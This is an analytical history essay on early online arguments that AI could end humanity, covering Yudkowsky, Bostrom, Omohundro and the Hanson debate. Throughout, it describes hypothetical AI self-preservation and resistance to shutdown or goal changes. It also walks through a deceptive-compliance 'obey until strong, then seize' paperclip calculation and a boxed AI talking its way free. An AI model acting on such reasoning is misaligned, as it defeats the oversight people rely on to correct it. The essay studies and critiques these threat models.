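# How online communities presented AI as a threat to human survival, 2008 to 2015

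## The people, websites and ideas in place by 2008

Between 2008 and 2015 a small group of writers, most of them posting on the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer born in 1979, worked on the problem full-time at a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, ran Overcoming Bias and disagreed with much of what Yudkowsky wrote there. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, supplied much of the academic vocabulary.

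Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. In an intelligence explosion, an AI repeatedly improves its own design, and each improvement makes it better at making the next. "Singularity" is a looser word for a point at which AI changes the world faster than people can follow or predict. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI whose designers have given it goals that are good for humanity, and an "unfriendly AI" was the opposite.

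Framing is how a writer presents a problem, including what the writer names as the danger, its cause, its remedy and its closest comparisons. It matters here because the idea that machines might design better machines and leave people behind was more than forty years old by 2008, and earlier writers had drawn quite different lessons from it.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The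 first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good put that condition in a subordinate clause. His summary of the paper begins with the hopeful claim that "the survival of man" depends on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century, and guessed that it would run on "vast artificial neural circuitry".

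Good saw the danger and said more about it elsewhere. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the relevant passages in a timeline of early ideas compiled by Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the Singularity Institute in 2011. In 1959 Good wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained that a power switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The timeline begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who proposed destroying every machine before machines could supplant people.

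Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, named the idea the "technological singularity" and estimated when it would happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their machines, or biologists improving the brain directly.

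Vinge quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine it, and compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also thought that building in rules would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the people who left them out. In his view, the same competition made the development impossible to stop, even if every government feared it.

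Yet Vinge treated extinction as only one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He spent much of the essay on gentler routes to the Singularity, through better links between people and computers. Twelve years later, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future he could see, but still conceded that it could itself be a catastrophe.

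Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) supplied the category into which the later argument about AI fitted. It sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly, and defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, humanity could survive an existential disaster but permanently lose most of its future. Bostrom argued that societies learn to manage fires and epidemics by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction, so precautions have to be taken before there is any experience to base them on.

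Bostrom also held that an outcome is a risk whenever people cannot rule it out. Some physicists had worried that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but by Bostrom's standard the test was still an existential risk, given what people knew at the time. Under this permissive standard, ignorance about future machines is a reason for concern about AI. Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly by probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules), nuclear war, and somebody switching off a computer simulation that we might be living in. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion and gave no calculation for it.

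The AI entry is one short paragraph. In its example, a superintelligence is given a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. The cause is the programmers' mistake about goals rather than anyone's malice. By 2008, the danger of such mistakes had become the core of Yudkowsky's case.

### The mailing lists and Yudkowsky's change of mind

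Most of the people who brought these ideas to the blogs had met by email. The Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, served transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans past their natural limits. Hanson was a member, Bostrom joined in 1995, and Yudkowsky posted there heavily as a teenager. In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, then opened the discussion to the list. Part of the exchange survives in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), where subscribers argue about the pace of change. One subscriber, Hal Finney, suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead while others held back. In February 2000 Yudkowsky launched a second list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), for discussing superintelligent AI and other far-reaching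 technologies.

Yudkowsky was an enthusiast when he joined these lists. On 18 November 1996, aged seventeen, he posted *Sites*, a message that announced two new web pages and offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). In September 2008, he wrote a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias about what he had believed and why he had stopped believing it.

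Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* describes an argument he held in 1997. It borrows the idea of expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. If nothing is really worth doing, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility adds nothing to the expected value of any action and cannot affect a choice. Yudkowsky concluded that one may therefore act as if life has a meaning. People had failed for 2,500 years to discover that meaning, so he thought they should build a superintelligence to find it. In his view, anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity was saying either that this would be the right thing to do, or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting.

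By 2008 Yudkowsky thought the argument had more flaws than he could count. The most important one for AI was his unnoticed assumption that any mind able to work out what is right would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence might want anything. He had also believed that time was short, because weapons based on nanotechnology might arrive first, and he had used this urgency as an excuse for not defining his terms.

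Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes his first doubt, in 2000, as a minor one. Some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless, which would give them a reason to oppose his project. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for it. Yudkowsky began to work out how programmers might write a fallback morality into an AI, as a patch for a theory he still thought was sound. The work forced him into technical detail and led in 2001 to a long document, *Creating Friendly AI*.

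Yudkowsky did not fully reverse his position until late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration without feeling that failure was possible. He now concluded that a project could follow the rules of science, mean well, be better than all its rivals, and still kill everyone. He thought the only safe course was to stop and admit "I don't know how to do this yet", and noted that this admission greatly lowered a person's status among AGI researchers.

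Yudkowsky wrote these posts six or more years after the events they describe, and he had a lesson to teach. He warned that he did not trust his reconstruction of his old reasoning. The outline is still reliable, because documents from the time confirm where he started. One is the 1996 message. Another, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), set out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute, which opened in July 2000 with Atkins's money, grew out of a wish to bring superintelligence about.

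After his views changed in 2002, Yudkowsky still meant to create a superintelligence, but only after solving the problem of its goals. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under the post that Friendly AI would probably take longer to solve than AGI would take to build, so a group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race and have no effect on the outcome. He added that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI and AGI were one problem, since doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", and that fear of rivals had led others to skip the basic questions. His reply did not answer Legg's point about the race. Another reader, signing as Cormac, asked how much Yudkowsky's large past errors had lowered his confidence in his current views, and remarked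 that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake.

### The institutes and the blogs

For years the Singularity Institute was little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's research. It hired an executive director in 2004. In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000, and the same year it held the first of its annual Singularity Summits, which brought technologists and investors together to hear about future technology and, along the way, about the risks of AI. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and a few collaborators also worked on the mathematics of self-improving AI. They published almost none of it, partly for fear of speeding up AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. An outsider in 2008 could therefore judge the institute by its essays and hardly at all by technical results. (It changed its name in 2013 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,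 or MIRI.)

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks, as the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry notes. Unlike the Californian nonprofit, the institute was part of a university and had academic philosophers on its staff. It covered many hazards besides AI.

The two circles shared a blog. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group site about errors in human reasoning, and AI was not its declared subject. An early list of 21 contributors, reproduced in Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Finney and Anders Sandberg, who had all posted on the Extropians list, as well as academics such as the economist Justin Wolfers. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily on probability, language, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI, in posts that became known as the Sequences. He wanted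 them to help create a community that could reason correctly about superintelligence beforehand, because humanity might get only one attempt at it.

Yudkowsky opened a test version of LessWrong in late February 2009, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its initial content, and other users could post from 5 March. The site let readers vote on comments and write their own articles. Rice also mentions that the site initially banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI. Early visitors therefore came to a forum about clear thinking, and many encountered the argument about AI only after absorbing the style of reasoning that supported it.

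### AI as it stood in 2008

Computers at the time gave these readers little reason for alarm. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Other programs filtered spam, ranked search results or transcribed speech with frequent mistakes, and in 2007 a few driverless cars had finished a race through mock city streets on a closed military base. Researchers call such systems narrow AI because each handles one kind of task and cannot apply its skill to others. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simulated neurons on large amounts of data, had not yet produced the image-recognition results that won over researchers in 2012.

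Few researchers claimed to be working on general intelligence. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes a field in which people either professed to know how to build an AGI or worked on narrow AI because they didn't know how. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI depended mainly on new insights in software rather than on better hardware, which made its arrival hard to predict. In November 2015, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* still reported that AI systems "can barely guide robots to open doors", and gave this as one reason many prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible. People who argued in 2008 that AI was dangerous had no working system to cite as evidence, and relied entirely on reasoning about machines that nobody knew how to build.

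## The argument for extinction as it stood in 2008 and 2009

Nobody in 2008 had set the case out as a list. Its parts lay scattered over a book chapter, a conference paper and dozens of blog posts, and readers had to put them together for themselves. They come to six premises and a conclusion:

1. People can, in principle, build a mind far more capable than their own.
2. Such a mind could gain decisive power, enough to get its way whatever people did.
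3. Its goals need not resemble human goals.
4. For almost any goal, it would do better by taking resources and by stopping anyone from switching it off or changing it.
5. What people value is complicated, and a goal that leaves out one part of it can lose nearly all of it.
6. A failure might leave nobody able to try again.

The conclusion was that the first such mind would probably kill everyone, or leave a future containing almost nothing people would care about, unless its designers already knew how to give it the right goals.

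The book chapter was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted two years earlier for a collection that Bostrom was co-editing. Yudkowsky called the draft the new standard introduction to Friendly AI when he requested comments on it, and asked people to redirect their old links to it. The chapter gives no probability for the catastrophe. Yudkowsky pointed out that there were statistics for asteroid strikes but not for AI, and thought this lack made AI more worrying. He also wrote that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

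Years later he produced a numbered list and challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which items he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed with the part of the first item that said AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of it too full of jargon to judge.

### How capable, and how powerful

Premise 1 needed the least defence. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so physical processes can produce intelligence. In the chapter, Yudkowsky added that the fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and that nerve signals travel at no more than about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that a brain could run a million times faster than ours without breaking any physical law, and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. This establishes that such a machine is possible, but not how or when anyone will build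 one.

Premise 2 is much harder to establish. Yudkowsky thought most people underrate intelligence because the word makes them picture a professor beside a businessman, when they should picture a human beside a mouse. On that scale, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. He answered the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that intelligence produced guns. Nothing about early humans' teeth or claws would have suggested that their descendants would one day drive tanks.

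Yudkowsky then sketched how a fast mind with no body might begin to act on the physical world. In his scenario, the mind works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes molecules to order, and gets somebody, through payment or deception, to mix the vials that come back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week, but he said that he had made the scenario up and thought a smarter mind would find a better route.

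*That Alien Message*, a post of May 2008, puts humanity in the position of a superintelligent AI. People discover that slow, rather dim beings are running our universe as a simulation and sending signals into it. Over generations, people deduce the outsiders' physics from a few frames of data, then talk them into mixing some proteins, and the outsiders lose control of their world before they can react. The post's most quoted claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of General Relativity as a possible theory "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI later cited the line as a prime example of overstating what intelligence alone can do.

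The reader had a point, because thinking of a theory is much easier than testing it. Three frames of a falling apple are consistent with a great many theories, and choosing between them requires measurements, which take time and equipment. The protein scenario has the same weakness, since it needs an untested design to work at the first or second attempt. Yudkowsky would reply that molecules react in far less than a millionth of a second, so experiments need not be slow once the machine has small, fast tools. But the machine would first have to rely on people, who work slowly, to make those tools. The premise also assumes that no rival of similar ability would stop the machine, which depends on how quickly one AI could surpass the others.

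### Goals that need not resemble ours

The argument for premise 3 starts with a map of all possible minds. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine all humans inside one tiny circle on it and all biological life inside a slightly larger one. The rest of the map is open to AI designers. He wrote that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

In June 2008 *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* pointed out that a trillion bits could specify up to two to the power of a trillion different minds. A claim that all of these minds behave in some way has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them does has as many chances to be true. The claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind would be kind is therefore extraordinarily strong. Yudkowsky had believed a version of it himself in 1997.

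The chapter calls the more common mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. An example is the argument that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The speaker assumes that the machine will do what it could do, without considering whether it would want to. Yudkowsky applied this to pessimists as well as optimists. "It could wipe us out, so it will" is the same mistake as "it could cure every disease, so it will". He also used it against people who said that Friendly AI was impossible because a clever machine could always rewrite its own goals. He replied that the machine would be able to, but would need a reason. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, for example, because he currently does not want anyone to die.

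*Ghosts in the Machine*, also from June 2008, disputes a less obvious assumption. People who talk about programming an AI often imagine a sensible little person inside the computer who reads the code as orders and can object if the orders are stupid. There is no such person. The code makes up the AI, so the AI will have good sense only if somebody has written code that produces it.

Some AGI researchers disagreed. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", so capable systems would tend to become ethical however they started out. Agents who need one another do have good reasons to keep promises and share, but a machine with decisive power would not need anyone, so this objection works only if premise 2 is false.

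The counting argument has a different problem. Programmers do not pick minds off the map at random. They design for a purpose, test what they have built and discard what misbehaves, so the number of unfriendly minds on the map says little about the chance that somebody will build one. Yudkowsky half conceded this. He told readers not to make claims about all possible minds, and described the task as choosing one particular mind whose good effects somebody could justify in advance. Premise 3 says only that a machine's goals *need not* resemble ours, and in that form it holds. To reach the conclusion, the argument needs "probably will not", and the support for that comes from premise 5. (Bostrom later named premise 3 the orthogonality thesis.)

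### Omohundro's chess robot

Premise 4 came from outside Yudkowsky's circle of bloggers. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, wrote *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) for the first conference on AGI, held in Memphis in March 2008. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the transcript of his ten-minute presentation. An earlier speaker, discussing military robots, had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told them that a chess robot could be dangerous too, and that it would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless somebody designed it very carefully.

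He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its makers built it. The rest of his argument follows from asking which actions would help such a system achieve its goal.

- **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm means better chess for ever after, so the robot will try to improve its own software and hardware. If programmers block this, it will treat the block as one more problem to solve.
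- **Clear goals.** Future versions of the robot will also modify themselves. To keep them working for its present goal, the robot has to state that goal exactly.
- **Goal preservation.** A robot that someone has reprogrammed to play draughts will play less chess. Judged by its present goal that is a bad outcome, so it will resist.
- **Self-protection.** A robot that is switched off plays no chess.
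- **Resources.** Matter, energy, space and time help with nearly every goal, and the robot has no built-in concern for whoever owns them now.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a fuller version of the same argument, adds that a machine would make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less.

Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics, which holds that an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they pay $100 for each move to a city they prefer, after three moves they are back where they began and $300 poorer. Competitors exploit such inconsistencies in companies and animals, but only the ones they have already found. A machine that can inspect its own code could look for all of its inconsistencies and remove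 them. Omohundro therefore expected advanced AIs to converge on a single design, the rational agent of economics textbooks.

He admitted exceptions. A machine whose goal was for its stored goal to read zero would change the stored goal immediately. A machine short of memory might delete the parts of its goal it never expected to use. Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, suggested that a machine might give itself the goal of taking revenge, and let its rivals see this, to deter them from attacking. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* entry mentions other exceptions, such as a machine that aims to use as few resources as possible.

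*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) recalls that some people who heard this argument stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told Omohundro that he was attributing human traits to machines, or that the argument applied only to creatures that had evolved. He answered that the logic also covers committees and bacteria, and that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it.

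A decade after the talk, the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University made a more precise objection. It argued in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs. Deep Blue, for example, had no representation of its power supply, so it could not have planned to protect it. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can predict how their actions will affect the wider world, including themselves, and he did limit it to "sufficiently powerful" systems. The chess example is useful to him because it sounds harmless, but it also makes the argument seem to apply to machines it does not cover.

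The theorem also proves less than Omohundro wanted. It rules out going round in circles between Memphis and Chicago, but not a machine that prefers to stay off once its owner has switched it off, because that preference is consistent. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this, since designers can counteract one, and he was fairly hopeful that they would. In 2016 he still saw no evidence that giving machines safe goals was extremely hard, though he warned that simple fixes tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. A person could therefore accept all of premise 4 and still not expect extinction.

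### A paperclip maximizer makes a choice

The best-known illustration, the paperclip maximizer, combines premises 2, 3 and 4. It is an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom had used the example in print in 2003, and Yudkowsky's posts made it the community's standard one. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky wrote that the AI picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

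When outcomes are uncertain, it ranks plans by expected value, with paperclips as the only thing that counts:

expected paperclips = (paperclips if the plan works × chance that it works) + (paperclips if it fails × chance that it fails)

In this example, which uses invented figures, the machine runs a factory and is comparing four plans. A plan that fails yields nothing because the owners scrap the machine.

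| Plan | Paperclips if it works | Chance | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the owners for a century | 100 billion | 100% | 100 billion |
| Seize the planet's iron now | 100 billion billion | 1% | 1 billion billion |
| Obey until strong, then seize the iron | 100 billion billion | 90% | 90 billion billion |
| The same, but leave people enough to live on | 99 billion billion | 90% | 89.1 billion billion |

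Seizing the iron now would fail 99 times in 100, but its expected score is still ten million times that of a century of obedience. The machine would choose it over obedience at any chance of success better than one in a billion. Waiting until it is stronger scores higher still, so the machine behaves impeccably while it is weak, and its owners learn nothing from its good behaviour. The last row shows why people die. Sparing them would mean one per cent fewer paperclips, and their survival adds nothing to the score.

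Two features of the example produce this result. One is the size of the prize, which assumes that the machine could take over a planet. If the chance of success were one in a trillion, it would go on running the factory. The other is that the goal has no upper limit. If the same machine's goal were to make a million paperclips by December, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, obeying would score perhaps 0.99 and an immediate attempt at conquest 0.01, so it would obey. It would still have some use for power, because making sure that nobody could switch it off before December could raise 0.99 to 0.999. But seeking a little more security is very different from seeking all the iron on Earth, and the writings of 2008 and 2009 mostly discuss the latter.

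### Smiling faces

Nobody intends to build a paperclip maximizer, but premise 5 is supposed to show that people trying to build something much better could end up with something just as bad. The main test case for this premise was a real proposal.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had suggested in 2001 that intelligent machines should have unconditional love for all humans as their basic emotion. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more powerful machines as innate values, so that the machines were rewarded when humans were happy and punished when they were unhappy. Yudkowsky asked in his draft chapter what would happen if the recogniser also counted a tiny picture of a smiley-face as happiness. A superintelligence built on it might fill the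 galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) made two objections. The first was that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for separating a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. The second was that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself, because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Hibbard thought this showed a "preference for drama over reason".

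Yudkowsky took up the second objection in August 2008, in *Magical Categories*, by retelling an old story. He had never managed to trace its source, and it may not be true. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but fails when the Pentagon tries it. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloud.

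Examples never settle which concept a learner should draw from them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that count and those that don't, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of the number of images. Yudkowsky imagined training an AI on three smiles, along with some frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The AI later encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smileys. It could classify the smileys as smiles or exclude them, and either choice would fit every training example. People find the right answer obvious because they already know what they want the AI to do, but the AI has only the examples and whatever way of generalising its designers gave it.

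Hibbard was partly right. A superintelligence surely could tell a smiley from a face, and a learner that generalises well will ignore most of the absurd concepts in Yudkowsky's count, as people do, so the size of that count does not show that a learner will go wrong. But his charge of contradiction fails because it confuses recognising a difference with acting on it. If the engineers lock in the machine's values while its recogniser is still crude, the later superintelligence can understand that they never meant smileys, but nothing in Hibbard's scheme makes it act on that understanding. *Ghosts in the Machine* makes the same point, which is a stronger reply to Hibbard than the one about tanks.

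*Magical Categories* ends by arguing that Hibbard's scheme would fail even if the machine learned exactly what he means by a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it can wire a face into a permanent smile and make copies. Yudkowsky's chapter separates technical failure, where the code does not do what its author thinks it does, from philosophical failure, where the code does what its author thinks but the author asked for the wrong thing. Hibbard's reply dealt with the technical failure. He had already revised the scheme in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then manufacture things resembling programmers who say yes.

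### Why a near miss might be worth nothing

The smile case shows that a simple stand-in for human values can go badly wrong. *Value is Fragile* makes the larger claim that an almost complete copy of those values can be nearly as bad. Yudkowsky said that this claim relied on more of his writing than any other he had made, and that a proper defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on Overcoming Bias.

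He gave three examples. One mind has every human value except a dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. The third makes real discoveries but does not value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He said he did not know whether the third was possible.

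Yudkowsky thought science fiction readers would call him narrow-minded, since a galaxy of strange beings with strange pursuits might be splendid. He agreed that it might be, but argued that wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer does not share. He also imagined readers objecting that a superintelligence would notice that its goal was worthless and correct it. He replied that a goal can only be worthless by some standard, and that the standard by which paperclips are worthless exists only in human brains.

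How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that has nine in full but lacks the tenth scores 9 out of 10 if the scores are added, and zero if they are multiplied. In all three of Yudkowsky's examples, one missing ingredient makes the whole future worthless. The examples are persuasive, but he chose them for that reason, and he acknowledged that not every omission would have this effect.

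Members of LessWrong later questioned this argument. *On the fragility of values*, a post on the site, argued that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly sturdy afterwards. If a machine maximises the whole of human value plus some foreign goal, the result is probably still good, because looking after people would take only a small part of its resources. The damage comes from leaving a value out. Members also pointed out in the discussion that something can be plentiful without anybody maximising it, as carbon dioxide is today, so a value missing from the machine's goal might still appear as a by-product. This is more likely for freedom or knowledge, which are useful for many purposes, than for enjoyment, which an efficient machine may have no use for.

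A boring future could also have people in it. Premise 5 supports an existential risk in Bostrom's broad sense, which covers more than extinction. To conclude that people would die, the argument must also rely on premises 2 and 4 for the claim that a machine would seek people's resources and be able to take them.

### Only one attempt

Engineers usually get difficult things right by getting them wrong first. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why this might not work for a superintelligence.

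One is that tests can mislead. The smile machine passes every trial its makers can run because pleasing people is then its only way to get smiles, and it fails only when it has other options. It can pass without deceiving anyone, but a machine that understood its position could also pass by pretending, like the one in the third row of the table.

The other is that the makers lose the ability to correct the machine. While they are cleverer than it is, they can change its code without its agreement. Once it is cleverer, they need its agreement, and by premise 4 it will not agree. The chapter concluded that somebody would have to get Friendly AI right the first time, before anybody else built an AI to a lower standard. The only protection Yudkowsky trusted was a machine that did not want to hurt anyone. He rejected plans that relied on monitoring the machine against its will, on military force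 or on a reward button, because a cleverer mind could get round them all.

He thought other AGI researchers had not grasped this. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that they could vividly imagine a rival building AGI first or the venture capital running out, but that "six billion bodies falling" was not real to them in the same way.

This premise depends heavily on the second. If AIs improve slowly and the early ones are too weak to win, some will misbehave in ways that people survive and can study. Yudkowsky conceded this in the chapter, writing that without a sharp jump in intelligence it should be possible to switch to a broader effort to make most AIs friendly. He thought a sharp jump was likely, though he declined to put narrow limits on his estimate. He preferred to plan for the harder case.

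### Villains, evolution and atoms

Anyone who warned about AI in 2008 risked sounding as if they were describing a film. Yudkowsky responded by criticizing the films himself for giving nonhuman minds human reactions. In *The Matrix*, the program Agent Smith is cool and blank at first, but when he confesses how much humanity disgusts him, his face shows the ordinary human expression of disgust. Old magazine covers made the same mistake when they showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed, without noticing, that a giant insect would find the women as attractive as they did.

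Yudkowsky also cited some experimental evidence. Barrett and Keil (1996) studied people who firmly believed that God can be in many places at once. When these people retold stories about God, they described him as in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp and made the same kind of mistake, though less often. Yudkowsky concluded that even people who sincerely believe an AI would be nothing like a human will still imagine it as humanlike.

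The warning against thinking of machines as people was useful because it applied to both fears and hopes about them. He could use it to dismiss the idea of killer robots with a grudge, along with critics who thought this was what worried him. He could also tell optimists that they expected kindness from machines because they were making the same mistake. Omohundro was less careful. He described robots that had "drives" and behaved like sociopaths, so listeners had some reason to accuse him of thinking of machines as people.

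Evolution supplied most of the positive comparisons. Natural selection builds eyes and wings without a mind, which showed that a process can be powerful without being anything like a human. Before the 1960s, biologists often wrongly expected it to produce outcomes they would have liked, and found elaborate reasons why it should. The analogy is a good argument against assuming that power brings kindness. It is less good as a forecast, because engineers at least try to choose their target, while nobody chose natural selection's. Yudkowsky thought this difference might be smaller than it looks, because researchers who pile up algorithms that happen to work, without understanding why the whole thing works, are doing something rather like evolution. He compared early enthusiasts for neural networks to alchemists.

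Yudkowsky replaced hatred with indifference as the reason an AI might kill people. In the chapter's most repeated sentence, the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Saying that machines have no emotions or lust for power was therefore no longer an objection, because the argument did not depend on either. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, still describes an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect.

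The sentence relies on two easily missed assumptions. People are indifferent to most ants, and most ants are fine, so indifference alone need not be deadly. It becomes deadly when the machine wants an unlimited amount of something and can take whatever it likes.

### Where the weight falls

An argument that depends on six premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If somebody thought each premise was 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 53 per cent likely. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 26 per cent likely. Yudkowsky warned in his chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable and often more convincing. Either figure would still be alarming as a probability of human extinction, and he could fairly say that a sceptic has to do more than find one doubtful step. But both are far below the near-certainty in some of his posts.

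Some premises had better support than others. Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 3 is sound in its modest form, and premise 4 holds for machines that plan ahead in the real world and have goals with no natural limit. The case for premise 5 was good against attempts to write down human values in a few lines or learn them from a few photographs, but unproven against better methods that nobody had yet invented.

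The argument depended most on premise 2, which had the least support. If it is false, a machine with the wrong goals, such as the paperclip maximizer, could cause an industrial accident, perhaps a terrible one, but its makers could switch it off and try again. Premise 6 would then fail too, and Waser's argument for cooperation would regain its force. Yudkowsky supported premise 2 with the history of one species, some facts about neurons, and two stories involving proteins sent by post. A December 2025 review in Lawfare still listed whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity among the argument's open questions. Much depended on how far ahead of everyone else a single AI could get before anybody noticed, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in the last weeks of 2008.

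## The 2008 debate over a sudden takeoff

A hard takeoff, or "foom", is an intelligence explosion that takes days to months and leaves one system far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was likely enough to plan for, while Hanson thought it very unlikely. They argued about it on Overcoming Bias, briefly in June 2008 and then almost daily from 12 November into December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a free e-book, reprints the exchange and its sequels.

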